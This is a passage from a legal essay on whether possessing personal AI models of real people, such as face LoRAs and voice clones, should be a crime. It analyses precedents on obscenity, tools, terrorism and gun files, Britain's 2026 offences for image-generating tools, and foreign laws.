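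The appeal failed. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, and Lee answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly done so too. The government's other arguments closely resembled those of 2002. Lee had misgivings about applying a decision made before these image generators existed, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. In a separate opinion, Lee and Judge Kolar asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They raised a newer argument that the government had not made: researchers have found real abuse images in a major AI training dataset, so demand for AI-made pictures might increase demand for real ones to train on. Calvert also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026).

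The ruling is narrow, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor. The year before, in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the appeals court for several Midwestern states had rejected a free-speech challenge from a man convicted of *receiving* obscene anime images of children who did not exist. Americans may therefore have a right to keep such images at home even though they have no right to receive them.

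The best argument for banning possession of a face model of an adult is that the person is real. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court declined to rule on "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of an actual child to make it sexual, but remarked that they affect the interests of real children. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), another federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction for possessing pornographic pictures that put a real child's face on adults' bodies. A face model can likewise put the face of anyone it depicts, including an adult, into sexual pictures.

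But the other reasons fit badly. A face model made from holiday photographs does not record a crime. Some people pay for these models, as the Civitai bounties show, and *Osborne*'s argument about the market has some force in those cases. It does not apply to a man who trains a model at home for his own use, because he is not buying it from anyone. The Court has also never extended *Ferber* to adults. If *Stanley* protects a man who keeps an obscene film of adults, it is hard to see why he should have less protection for a file that contains no picture at all.

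The existing statutes would not easily cover a model either. US federal law defines a "visual depiction" to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". A photo file fits that definition because any image viewer turns it into the same picture every time. A LoRA needs a base model and a prompt to produce a picture, and it can be used to make any number of pictures that don't exist yet. A court would have to read the definition very broadly to treat a LoRA as a visual depiction.

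### Articles for fraud, burglary and counterfeiting

A personal model is more like a tool than a picture, and the law has long punished people for possessing criminal tools. Dubber lists New York offences of possessing burglary tools, forgery devices and eavesdropping devices. The justification is that police should be able to act before a burglar enters the house.

Most burglary tools are also ordinary tools, such as screwdrivers, so these offences generally require proof of intent to use them in a crime. In England, a person "goes equipped" for burglary or theft only if they have the article with them away from home, for use in the crime. New York's law on forgery devices requires proof of intent for some equipment but not all. For equipment specifically designed for forgery, such as an engraved plate, the prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant knew what it was. For equipment that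 merely could be used in forgery, such as a good printer, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant meant to use it that way or let someone else do so.

A defendant's main answer to a possession charge that requires intent is to deny the intent. Laws that do not require intent tend to allow an excuse instead. England's counterfeiting law, for example, punishes people who knowingly have equipment specially made for forging banknotes, unless they have lawful authority or excuse.

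Most personal models are probably more like the printer than the engraved plate, which would make intent essential to the offence. Someone who wanted a strict law would compare a face model to the plate, because both are made to reproduce one particular thing. But a face model can have plenty of innocent uses, while a plate for printing twenty-pound notes has hardly any outside a central bank. A model trained on explicit pictures of somebody who never agreed to it is closer to the plate.

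For some voice clones, this kind of offence may already exist. England's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to have "any article" for use in fraud, and defines "article" to include electronic programs and data. A swindler who has cloned a young man's voice to phone the man's grandmother for money is probably guilty before making the call. The prosecutor does not have to show that the swindler had a particular victim in mind, since a general intention to use the clone for fraud is enough. The police could act as soon as they had evidence of the plan. A comedian who had the same clone but did not intend to defraud anyone would not be guilty of this offence.

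The Fraud Act does not help the victim of a sexual deepfake, because fraud is about money and property. But a legislature could copy the Act's structure and, where making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is a crime, add an offence of having a personal model for use in making one. Britain's 2026 offences on image-generating tools also treat software as something a criminal uses.

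### Information useful to terrorists or abusers

Britain's terrorism laws go further than its laws on tools. Duff's *A Criminal Law for Citizens* describes them as part of a growing class of "ancillary" offences, which punish conduct that might contribute to some other crime. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000, for example, makes it an offence to possess an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The prosecutor has to establish grounds for suspicion, and the defendant can answer that there was no such purpose.

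Section 58 of the same Act applies to anyone who has a document containing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. The prosecutor does not have to prove or even suggest that the holder is a terrorist. The House of Lords decided in *R v G* (2009) that it was enough for the defendant to know that they had the document and what sort of information was in it. One of the two defendants, a mentally ill prisoner, had collected the material to provoke the prison staff, and the court held that this was not a reasonable excuse.

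The "reasonable excuse" defence does much to limit section 58. Parliament later specified that it includes journalism, academic research, and cases where the person had no reason to believe the document contained the kind of information the section covers. If the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A 2015 law on manuals for abusing children has a similar structure, with defences for people who had a legitimate reason to possess the item, did not know what it was, or received it unasked and got rid of it within a reasonable time.

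In *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, Florence Lee calls offences like these "pre-inchoate", meaning that they impose liability even earlier than preparation. Ordinary criminal law already punishes attempts, and some statutes punish preparation, but a person who downloads a document may have done neither.

The justification is the scale of the possible harm. A bomb may kill dozens of people, and a legislature might reasonably accept some unfairness to harmless readers to prevent that. A face model can cause serious and lasting harm to the person it depicts, but not on that scale. Millions of people also have an innocent reason to make a model of a friend or a singer, whereas few need a bomb manual. If lawmakers copied section 58, the comedian with a clone of the prime minister would have to give an excuse in court, and a fan with a model of a favourite singer might not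 have an excuse that a jury would find reasonable.

The precedent is most worrying for persona models made from written instructions, because they really are information in this sense and can be hard to distinguish from a novelist's notes.

### Gun files, and when code counts as speech

Like LoRAs, files for printing guns are small and easy to copy, and they do nothing until their holder puts them into a machine. The justification for regulating gun files is that a 3D printer can use them to make a working gun with no serial number, which the police cannot trace.

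Governments punish different conduct involving files for 3D-printing guns. A 2018 New Jersey law prohibits giving the files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers, and prohibits those people from printing guns, but it does not prohibit possessing the files. In 2023, Canada made it a crime to possess them for the purpose of making or trafficking in guns. New South Wales, in Australia, bans possession with a maximum sentence of 14 years, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any plan to print. Its statute has defences for people who did not know and could not reasonably have known that they had the file, and for people who received it unasked and took reasonable steps to get rid of it once they realized what it was. It also defines possession to include control of a file on someone else's computer, inside or outside the state, which would cover most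 cloud storage.

New South Wales has no equivalent of the First Amendment. In the United States, the first issue is whether a file like this is speech. Krause (2026) gave the most recent answer from a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed, which publishes gun files online, had challenged the New Jersey law.

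Three earlier rulings had encouraged the slogan that "code is speech". Two of them, *Bernstein* (1999), which the court later withdrew, and *Junger* (2000), involved professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. The judges in *Bernstein* relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain their ideas to one another. The judges in *Junger* went further and protected source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

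*Corley* (2001) was about a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate with each other in code, but held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, a test under which a law may restrict some speech if it serves a substantial public interest other than suppressing speech and does not restrict much more than it needs to. The law against the program passed this test because it applied to what the program did to the disc.

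Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not automatically cover it. Robbing a bank is not protected speech, even if it teaches someone how to rob a bank. Courts must look at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it expresses. The First Amendment does not cover code whose purpose and use are purely functional. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained which of its files the law affected or what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

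This ruling may not last. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed one on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

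On Krause's test, the file of a face model looks functional. Its users load it into a program to instruct a machine. Nobody reads its matrices to learn about the person, and its users do not exchange it to discuss ideas about faces. Defense Distributed argued that its files were "mere information stores" because they do not run by themselves. The holder of a LoRA could argue the same, but being unable to run by itself would not make the file any more expressive.

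The First Amendment usually protects the pictures a face model produces, but it does not protect the gun a gun file produces. A camera is not speech either, yet a law against owning cameras would plainly restrict photography. A court could therefore hold that a face model is not speech and still examine the ban closely, because the government is banning the file on account of the pictures. This makes the gun cases less helpful to prosecutors than they first appear. A ban limited to criminal uses of a face model would be much easier to defend than a ban on having one.

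Krause's opinion is more helpful on drafting. Defense Distributed had complained that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer, since a skilled programmer can use things that are useless to others. The court answered that the statute covered specific kinds of files if they could program a printer to make a gun, which a jury can decide from evidence. A law on personal models could likewise define them by what they can do, without naming LoRA or any other current format.

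### Objections to punishing possession

Several of these offences punish people for harm that may never happen. The English legal scholar Andrew Ashworth argued in 2011 that many offences meant to prevent a serious risk, such as the offence of having an illegal gun, are unfair and conflict with basic principles of criminal law.

One problem with possession offences is that a person who has a thing usually still has to decide to cause harm with it. A man with a face model of his neighbour can still decide not to make a damaging picture, and punishing him for having the model treats him as though he had already chosen to make one. Another problem is that possession is barely an act. A person can commit the offence by failing to get rid of something, and if the law presumes a dangerous purpose from the object itself, they may have to prove their innocence.

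Sentencing for possession is also difficult. A judge can compare two burglaries by what the burglars took and whom they frightened, but has much less to go on when possession has led to no harm. English firearms law shows how badly this can turn out, since even a person who honestly believes a prohibited gun is an antique is guilty under it.

Ashworth made two exceptions. He thought a possession offence could be fair if the prosecutor had to prove a further intent, or if it punished someone for failing to keep a dangerous object safe. The second exception would suit a speech clinic that left its patients' voice models on an unprotected server. Even if the staff meant no harm, they would be at fault for being careless with something that strangers could misuse.

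Dubber's objection is broader. He argues that once the state decides an object is dangerous, possession offences let it treat a person found near it as dangerous too, without asking what they did or meant to do. He sees these offences as a modern replacement for vagrancy laws, which let the police arrest people they regarded as undesirable.

His figures from New York give this some support. The state's 153 possession offences accounted for 106,565 arrests in 1998, nearly 18% of the total. Only 295 of those cases ended in a verdict from a judge or jury, including 129 acquittals, but 33,219 of the people arrested went to prison or jail. Almost all the convictions must have come from guilty pleas. He also describes a case in which a jury acquitted a man of burglary but convicted him of possessing the stolen goods, and he was sentenced to 25 years to life for the possession.

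Those are mostly drug and gun cases from a period of very aggressive policing, and officers are unlikely to stop people in the street and search them for LoRAs. But they do search phones and computers in all sorts of investigations. If having a personal model were an offence in itself, a detective who failed to prove fraud might find a face model of a celebrity on the suspect's laptop and charge the suspect with possessing it instead.

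The usual reply, that early intervention protects victims, would be a good one if there were evidence that people who have these files generally go on to do harm with them. Even for child abuse images, Lee looked at some of the research on whether viewing them leads to abusing children and found it inconclusive. There is no comparable research for face models of adults. Criminal law also already allows some early intervention. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for state laws, lets a jury treat possession of materials specially designed for crime as evidence of an attempt, if the defendant meant to commit the crime.

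Requiring proof of intent is a much better reply, because it answers Ashworth's main objection directly. Prosecutors could still prove intent without a finished deepfake. The training photographs may be explicit, or the man may have paired the face model with a second LoRA for nudity or saved a list of sexual requests that he had not yet run. A careful offender who leaves no such evidence will escape conviction, as he would under most criminal laws.

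A reasonable-excuse defence helps people with unusual but innocent purposes, including researchers like those who cloned voice actors without asking them. It works less well as a substitute for requiring proof of intent. *R v G* shows that a person with no terrorist plan can still be guilty if a court finds their explanation unreasonable, and people cannot easily predict what a jury will find reasonable. The defence is most useful alongside an intent requirement, for cases where the prosecutor has technically proved intent but the defendant was doing something like testing a platform's filters.

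Ashworth's criticism would be much weaker if making the model were itself a wrong to the person it depicts. A ban would then punish someone for keeping the product of a wrong, much as the law punishes someone for keeping a child abuse image. This view is defensible for a model trained to make sexual pictures of a woman who had refused permission. It is less persuasive for a fan's model of a singer, and a legislature that relied on it would need to explain what the wrong was.

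### What a defensible offence would require

A legislature could base an offence on the following elements, some of which have much better support than others.

1. *The file can produce a recognizable likeness of an identified real person.* Defining it by function would cover a LoRA, a merged model and whatever replaces them. New Jersey's gun-file law supports this approach. The wording should allow for a compatible base model, so that a defendant cannot escape because the LoRA does not run alone.

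2. *The defendant controls it.* The New South Wales law supports including files on a rented server, and *Porter* supports excluding files that the defendant can no longer recover. For a voice profile that only the company can run, the statute should specify whether being able to use it is enough.

3. *The defendant knows that they have it and that it depicts a real person.* The English defences for people with child abuse images protect someone who had no cause to suspect what a file was. For personal models, it would be better to make the prosecutor prove this knowledge, since so many files have names like "Test model".

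4. *The person depicted did not consent to the use the defendant intended.* None of the four precedents gives much help here. Children cannot consent to abuse images, and nobody asks a banknote for permission. The nearest equivalent is "lawful authority" in counterfeiting law. A licence for one film would not then excuse an actor's employer who kept the model to make pornography.

5. *The defendant means to use the file, or let someone else use it, to commit a specified crime.* Fraud and making sexual deepfakes are the obvious candidates, where the latter is a crime. The laws on fraud articles and forgery devices support this element, and so does Ashworth's argument. It would also help in American courts, because *Stanley* protects mere possession at home and gives no right to defraud people. The maximum sentence should be lower than for the completed crime.

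6. *There is a defence of reasonable excuse.* The defendant should only have to produce some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove, as under Britain's terrorism laws. The statute should list research, journalism and the testing of safety measures, and leave room for other excuses.

7. *People have time to delete a file they did not ask for or no longer have permission to keep.* The laws on child abuse images and gun files both protect those who promptly get rid of something they received unasked. Extending this to withdrawn consent would protect the former boyfriend from becoming a criminal on the day he receives his ex-partner's message.

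An offence like this would not cover a man who trains a face model of his neighbour, keeps it on his laptop and has no provable plan for it. To cover him, a legislature would have to drop the fifth element and justify the ban by arguing that having the model without her consent already wrongs her. The law on morphed images gives that argument some support when the person depicted is a child, but no precedent for adults is as strong.

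## Criminal offences for image-generating tools in Britain and elsewhere

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two offences in Britain for image-generating tools. Section 72 makes it an offence even to possess a tool for making sexual images of children. Section 99 makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of adults, but not to possess one. The House of Lords voted to criminalise possession of the adult tools too, but the government opposed this and the Act does not include it.

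Section 99 came into force on 29 June 2026. In late August the official text of the Act still marked section 72 as not in force. Ministers have since brought other parts into force, including offences of possessing certain kinds of pornography, which began on 6 November according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Section 72 may have started too, but it is unsafe to assume so.

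| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Images concerned | Sexual images of children, real or computer-made | Fake photographs or films that appear to show an adult in an intimate state |
| Making or adapting a tool | Offence | Offence |
| Supplying or offering one | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing one | Offence | No offence |
| Defence of not knowing what it was | For possession and supply | None |
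| Defence of taking precautions | None | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales, with near-identical sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland | England and Wales |

### What counts as a tool

Both sections apply to a "thing", which includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". LoRAs and merged models are information in electronic form, whatever their size, and a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs is a service.

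Both sections also cover things that facilitate the creation of the pictures, so it would be no defence that a LoRA needs a base model to make them.

The government added the words "a service" to section 72 when the bill was in the Lords. In Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)*, a transcript of the debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomes the change because much AI now runs in the cloud rather than on the user's hard drive. The added words work well against people who run such services, but it is harder to say when a customer possesses one. A customer with a paid account at a site that makes child abuse images can use the site whenever he likes, but the company controls it, and section 72 does not define possession.

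Neither section covers sound. During the bill's committee stage, Clement-Jones supported amendments to extend the intimate-image offences to audio recordings, but section 99 is limited to photographs and films. Someone who clones a colleague's voice to produce fake sexual recordings commits neither offence.

### Deciding what a tool is for

Many image models can produce a nude if the user tries hard enough, so it matters how the law decides what a tool is for. Under section 99, a person makes or supplies a generator of fake intimate images if a reasonable person would think so, "having regard to all the circumstances", so the maker's private intentions are not decisive. A jury could consider the model's training pictures, file description and sample images, and where the maker posted it.

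This spares prosecutors the main practical difficulty with intent requirements, which is proving what was in the maker's mind. It also means that someone can commit the offence by misjudging how their file looks to other people. That is a serious risk for a hobbyist, since anyone sentenced to at least 12 months for it goes on the sex offenders register. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police ten pages of guidance, but it is non-statutory, and the courts will decide what the test means.

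The definition of a "purported intimate image" covers pictures made with the person's consent. According to Helen Holder, a solicitor at the law firm KANGS, the picture must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, appear to be of an adult, and appear to show them in an intimate state. A pornographic performer who trains an explicit model of herself and sells it to subscribers therefore seems to be supplying a generator. She would have to rely on the defence that she took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without consent. That defence should usually succeed if the model only draws her, although a subscriber might still use it to make a picture she would never have agreed to.

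Section 72 covers a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" the images and has no reasonable-person test. A prosecutor therefore has to show that somebody built or modified the thing for that purpose, which leaves out most general-purpose tools. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, complained that the offence was too narrow to cover most service providers. Lord Russell called the specially designed tools the tip of the iceberg.

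Kidron proposed requiring providers of online services, including AI models, to assess and reduce the risk of people using them to make child abuse images. The Lords rejected this by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). This left an offence that fits a specialized LoRA much better than the base model it modifies.

### Defences and the burden of proof

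Both sections require the defendant to "prove" a defence. In English law this normally means showing that the defence is more likely than not to be true, although courts sometimes read such wording as requiring only some evidence, after which the prosecution must disprove the defence. Parliament expressly chose the lighter burden for the terrorism offences described earlier, but not for these offences.

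Under section 72, a person who received a generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who possessed or supplied one also has a defence if they can prove both that they did not know what it was and that they had no cause to suspect. Someone who copied thousands of vaguely named files in bulk could probably prove this, but it would be much harder for someone who noticed an alarming title and did nothing. People who make or adapt generators cannot use either defence.

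Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, people working for Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator) on online safety, and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Section 72 has no general defence for research or journalism. A separate part of the Act lets ministers authorize organizations to possess generators for purposes such as testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says developers previously could not test their models' safeguards because producing an illegal image was a crime even in a test.

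If a British academic team without such authorization collected and ran specialized image models, as Wang and colleagues did, and some turned out to be for generating child abuse images, its members would have to persuade a court that they were working to prevent crime or had no reason to suspect what the files were. The second argument would be difficult for people who had set out to find harmful models.

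Section 99 has the same defences for law enforcement, intelligence and Ofcom, and for taking all reasonable steps. This last defence suits a company that runs its own service, because it can block requests, check who is in an uploaded photograph and close accounts. It is little help to someone who publishes a LoRA, because they cannot control what people do with the file once they download it. Their better argument is that a reasonable person would not have regarded the file as a tool for fake nudes.

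### Hosts and company directors

The two sections have almost identical rules for hosts. A host does not commit an offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a generator and promptly removed it, or cut off access, once it knew. The definition of "internet service provider" includes any service available over the internet, so it covers hosting platforms such as Hugging Face as well as broadband companies. If a company commits either offence, a director who agreed to it or deliberately ignored it is also guilty.

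If an explicit model openly advertises its purpose, a complaint should be enough to give the host knowledge. An ordinary face model is more difficult because a moderator may know that the file depicts an actress but not that it is "for" fake nudes, which depends on circumstances the moderator may not see. The Act sets no deadline in hours for removing a generator, but platforms have 48 hours to remove intimate images, according to the government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

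Both offences also apply to UK nationals and UK companies that act abroad, but this is little help against a foreign developer who does everything overseas.

### Why section 99 leaves out possession

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led an independent review of pornography, proposed the possession offence in December 2025, during the bill's committee stage in the Lords. Her amendment would have made it a crime to possess software designed to make nude images of people without their consent.

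In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Clement-Jones says the amendment would close a loophole before it widened, and cites a 380% rise in AI-generated child exploitation imagery between 2023 and 2024. The rise is alarming, but it is weak evidence for the amendment because the bill already had an offence of possessing tools made to generate such imagery.

Viscount Colville, an independent peer, made the fullest case for a possession offence in the part of the debate that Parallel Parliament records. He argued that nudification apps had become so common in schools that pupils treated them as normal. The big app stores had promised not to sell them, but people could still get them elsewhere, and he did not trust technology companies to keep voluntary promises. He said a possession offence would increase the pressure on Ofcom and the government to close the apps down. He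 also pointed out that people can adapt an apparently ordinary model for nudification.

Most of this is an argument for acting against suppliers. Colville did not explain why prosecuting the teenagers and adults who have the apps would put more pressure on Ofcom than prosecuting the people who sell them. His remark about adapted models is more relevant to possession, since someone can adapt a model at home and never sell it.

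The government then introduced its own offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool, which became section 99. On 2 March 2026 peers voted to add a possession offence. Solicitor News' *House of Lords approves key amendments in crime and policing bill debate* (2026) describes the possession offence as covering software "capable of producing nude images of another person". If the amendment was that broad, it would have been a bad law, because ordinary photo editors and many base models can do this.

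The bill went back to the Commons with 532 Lords amendments, 27 of which the government had opposed, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). On 14 April the policing minister, Sarah Jones, asked MPs to reject the possession offence, by then called Lords amendment 505. In Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords amendments* (2026), Jones argues that the other measures would effectively ban nudification tools. She thought a separate possession offence would add little, partly because people use many of these tools on websites without possessing them. The Lords considered the Commons' changes two days later, and the Act as passed does not include the offence.

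Jones was right about many nudification websites, whose customers upload a photograph and receive a picture without ever having the software. The argument is much weaker for the files that people trade on Civitai and 4chan, which they download and run at home. It is also hard to reconcile with section 72, which covers possession even though many tools for child abuse images are online too.

The government could have made a better argument against Amendment 505. Possessing a child abuse image is already a crime in England, so banning possession of the tools used to make such images is a fairly natural extension. But possessing a fake intimate picture of an adult that someone else made is generally not a crime. The amendment would have produced the strange result that a person could lawfully keep fake nudes of a colleague but not the software used to make them.

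Jones accepted that convicted offenders should not be allowed to keep the pictures. The government introduced deletion orders, which let a court require a person convicted of an intimate-image offence to delete the images and any other intimate images of the same victim. As Jones described them, these orders apply to images. A face model trained on clothed photographs contains no intimate image, so an offender might comply with the order and still be able to use the model to replace the pictures he deleted. A court could confiscate his laptop under its general power over property used in crime, but he might have copied the model elsewhere.

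Parliament may return to the subject. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Justice opened an eight-week call for evidence on harms that current laws may not fully cover, including abuse of pictures that are not intimate. *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), the ministry's announcement, presents nudification tools as something the government has already dealt with.

### A face model of a named adult

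Suppose a man trains a LoRA for Flux on twenty photographs of his fully clothed neighbour. The LoRA works with an ordinary base model, and he could generate a fake nude of the neighbour by adding a second LoRA for nudity. Section 72 does not apply, because he did not make the LoRA to generate images of a child.

Whether he has broken section 99 depends on the circumstances surrounding the file. If he made it for a birthday card and has used it for nothing else, a reasonable person would not think he had made a generator of fake intimate images. If he trained it while following a guide to making fake nudes, and saved a list of sexual requests to try, a reasonable person probably would. He would then be guilty of making a generator even if he had not yet produced any pictures, and even though the file might be identical in both cases.

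This makes section 99 stricter than it first appears. It has no possession offence, but a person who trains a model at home has made it, and can commit an offence without showing it to anyone. Someone who combines a face model with a nudity LoRA in a single file has probably adapted a thing for the purpose, and the same applies to them.

The lack of a possession offence benefits people who got the file from somebody else. If the man sends it to a friend who has asked for a way to make fake nudes of her, he is guilty of supplying it, but the friend can keep it without committing an offence under section 99, unless he adapts it or passes it on. Anyone who made such a file before section 99 came into force on 29 June 2026 can also keep it, because the section does not apply to earlier acts. Prosecutors may also have trouble if the file is found on a shared computer, because they have to prove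 who made it, not just who had it.

Using the model to make an intimate picture of the neighbour without her consent is a different offence. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought that offence into force on 6 February 2026. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey of deepfake laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that only magistrates' courts can try it, and their sentencing powers are limited. So the man faces up to three years for making the model but considerably less for making the picture. This difference is sensible for a company whose app serves a million customers, but it is hard to justify for someone who trained one LoRA for his own use, since in his case the picture is surely worse than the preparation for it.

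### A model of a known child victim

Offenders also train models on abuse images of a particular child to make new images of a victim whose real abuse may have ended years ago. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, has reported finding such models.

Section 72 clearly covers such a model, because its makers built it to produce illegal images. Anyone who has it is guilty unless they can prove one of the defences. A collector who downloaded it and never ran it could go to prison for up to five years. A possession offence for tools is most useful here, because the older offence of possessing an indecent image is hard to apply to a file that contains no pictures.

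The case is less clear if somebody trained the model on ordinary photographs of the child. A mother who makes a face model of her daughter for a storybook does not commit an offence under section 72, because she did not make it to produce abuse images. A stranger might download a similar model of a child actor, intending to make abuse images with it. Nobody made or adapted that model for abuse images, so he does not seem to be guilty of possessing a generator, despite his intention. He would become guilty when he adapted the file or made an illegal picture, and prosecutors might try to charge him with an attempt before that.

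So guilt under section 72 depends more on what the file is for than on what its holder intends. Someone who has a purpose-built generator is guilty even without planning to use it, but someone who plans to do serious harm with an ordinary face model may not be.

### Why identity makes no difference

None of these results depends on whose likeness the model contains. A LoRA that draws only invented children is a generator under section 72, as is the victim's model. A nudification app contains nobody's likeness and can undress anyone whose photograph the user uploads, yet it is the main target of section 99. The model that the neighbour's admirer made for a birthday card contains a real, named person's likeness, but neither section covers it.

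The person's identity can still be useful evidence. If the model depicts the defendant's former girlfriend, who has refused to speak to him for a year, a jury may find it easier to infer why he made it. But prosecutors don't have to identify anyone the model depicts to get a conviction under either section. Neither section helps a woman whose only complaint is that a stranger has a model of her. She has to show that someone made or supplied it for sexual images.

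This considerably limits both offences as precedents for a ban on personal models. Each starts from a kind of use and bans the tools that serve it. A ban on personal models would start from the person depicted, and it would have to cover fraud, harassment and political fakes as well as sexual content, or its drafters would have to explain why it did not.

### Bans on tools outside Britain

The European Union took a regulatory approach. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add nudification to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The ban covers AI systems for making sexual or intimate material that depicts an identifiable person without their consent, as well as child abuse material. It applies to companies that sell systems to make such material or without reasonable safeguards against it. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026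 to comply.

The safeguards rule resembles the reasonable-steps defence in section 99, except that the EU has made a lack of safeguards part of the prohibition itself. The AI Act punishes prohibited practices with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines on this scale are a serious threat to a large developer but have almost no effect on an anonymous uploader.

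The AI Act also does not readily cover a file on somebody's laptop. Its prohibitions apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not to possessing it. Its duties for users exclude people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Act also distinguishes an AI system from an AI model, which needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company that offers a face model through a website is clearly running a system, but a bare LoRA on a hosting platform may not count as one.

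In the United States, Tennessee's law is further along than section 72, having been in force since July 2025. It makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, whereas section 72 requires the defendant to prove a lack of knowledge.

Texas law also covers adults, but does not punish possession. Since January 2026 it has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state's attorney general enforces the ban with civil penalties. The word "sole" leaves a large loophole for face models, since almost anyone who uploads one can point to some other use. Section 99's reasonable-person test would be much harder to avoid this way.

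China's rules on "deep synthesis", which came into force in January 2023, apply to companies that offer face or voice editing. These companies must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to obtain that person's separate consent. The rules come closer than the British offences to covering models of a particular person, because they apply to any editing of a real person's face or voice, sexual or not. But the company only has to prompt the user, and the rules do not cover a hobbyist who trains a model at home.

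According to Bailie's survey, South Korea sets a maximum of seven years in prison for creating a sexually explicit deepfake and three years for possessing, buying, saving or even watching one. The Netherlands punishes possession of a sexual image made without the person's knowledge or consent with up to one year in prison. Florida makes it an offence to possess an altered sexual picture of an identifiable person with the intent to maliciously promote it. This is close to the intent requirement that Ashworth recommended for possession offences generally.

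All three laws concern pictures that already exist. A man in Seoul who has a face model of a singer but no sexual pictures of her does not possess a deepfake, though he could make one in seconds. If he did, he would be committing the offence of creating it as well as that of possessing it, so the possession offence matters mainly for people who collect pictures made by others.

### Possessing a model of an identified adult

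None of the laws described here makes it a crime merely to possess a model of an identified adult. Section 72 and the Tennessee law punish possession of a tool only if it is for making images of children. South Korea and the Netherlands punish possession of sexual fakes of adults, but not possession of the tools used to make them. Section 99 punishes making a tool for fake intimate images of adults, and Parliament rejected an offence of possessing one.

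Such a law may still exist somewhere. Bailie's survey covers offences of creating, sharing and requesting pictures, so its omission of model files is not evidence either way. A prosecutor could also use a more general law in some cases, such as England's offence of having an article for use in fraud, which would cover a fraudster's voice clone.

South Korea is a plausible place for the first ban on possessing tools for sexual deepfakes of adults. It already punishes possession of the pictures, so a ban on the tools would avoid the inconsistency that amendment 505 would have created in England. Even in South Korea, a law on the model of the singer would probably depend on its sexual purpose. A legislature that wanted to ban the file because it depicts her, regardless of its intended use, could not copy any of these criminal statutes.

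## Likeness laws that reach tools as well as copies

Likeness laws let people sue over the use of their face or voice. Unlike the British criminal offences, they do not require proof that the result was sexual or that anyone used it for fraud. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends this kind of claim to software that makes likenesses, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would do so nationally. Both apply to people who distribute a personal model, but not to people who merely possess one.

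### Why the older law covers uses

The right of publicity grew out of commercial disputes. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), the federal appeals case that gave the right its name, two chewing-gum companies fought over pictures of baseball players. New York's older statute covers the use of a person's picture or voice "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade". California's covers knowing use in products or advertising.

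In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the singer Bette Midler refused to sing for a car commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told that singer to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California, even though nobody had copied a recording. The unlawful act was using the imitation in the commercial, and nobody suggested that the backing singer had wronged Midler by being able to imitate her or by practising in private.

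For most of the right's history there was little reason to regulate the means of making a likeness, because a camera or a talented mimic can reproduce almost anybody. A face model is unusual because it is made to reproduce one person.

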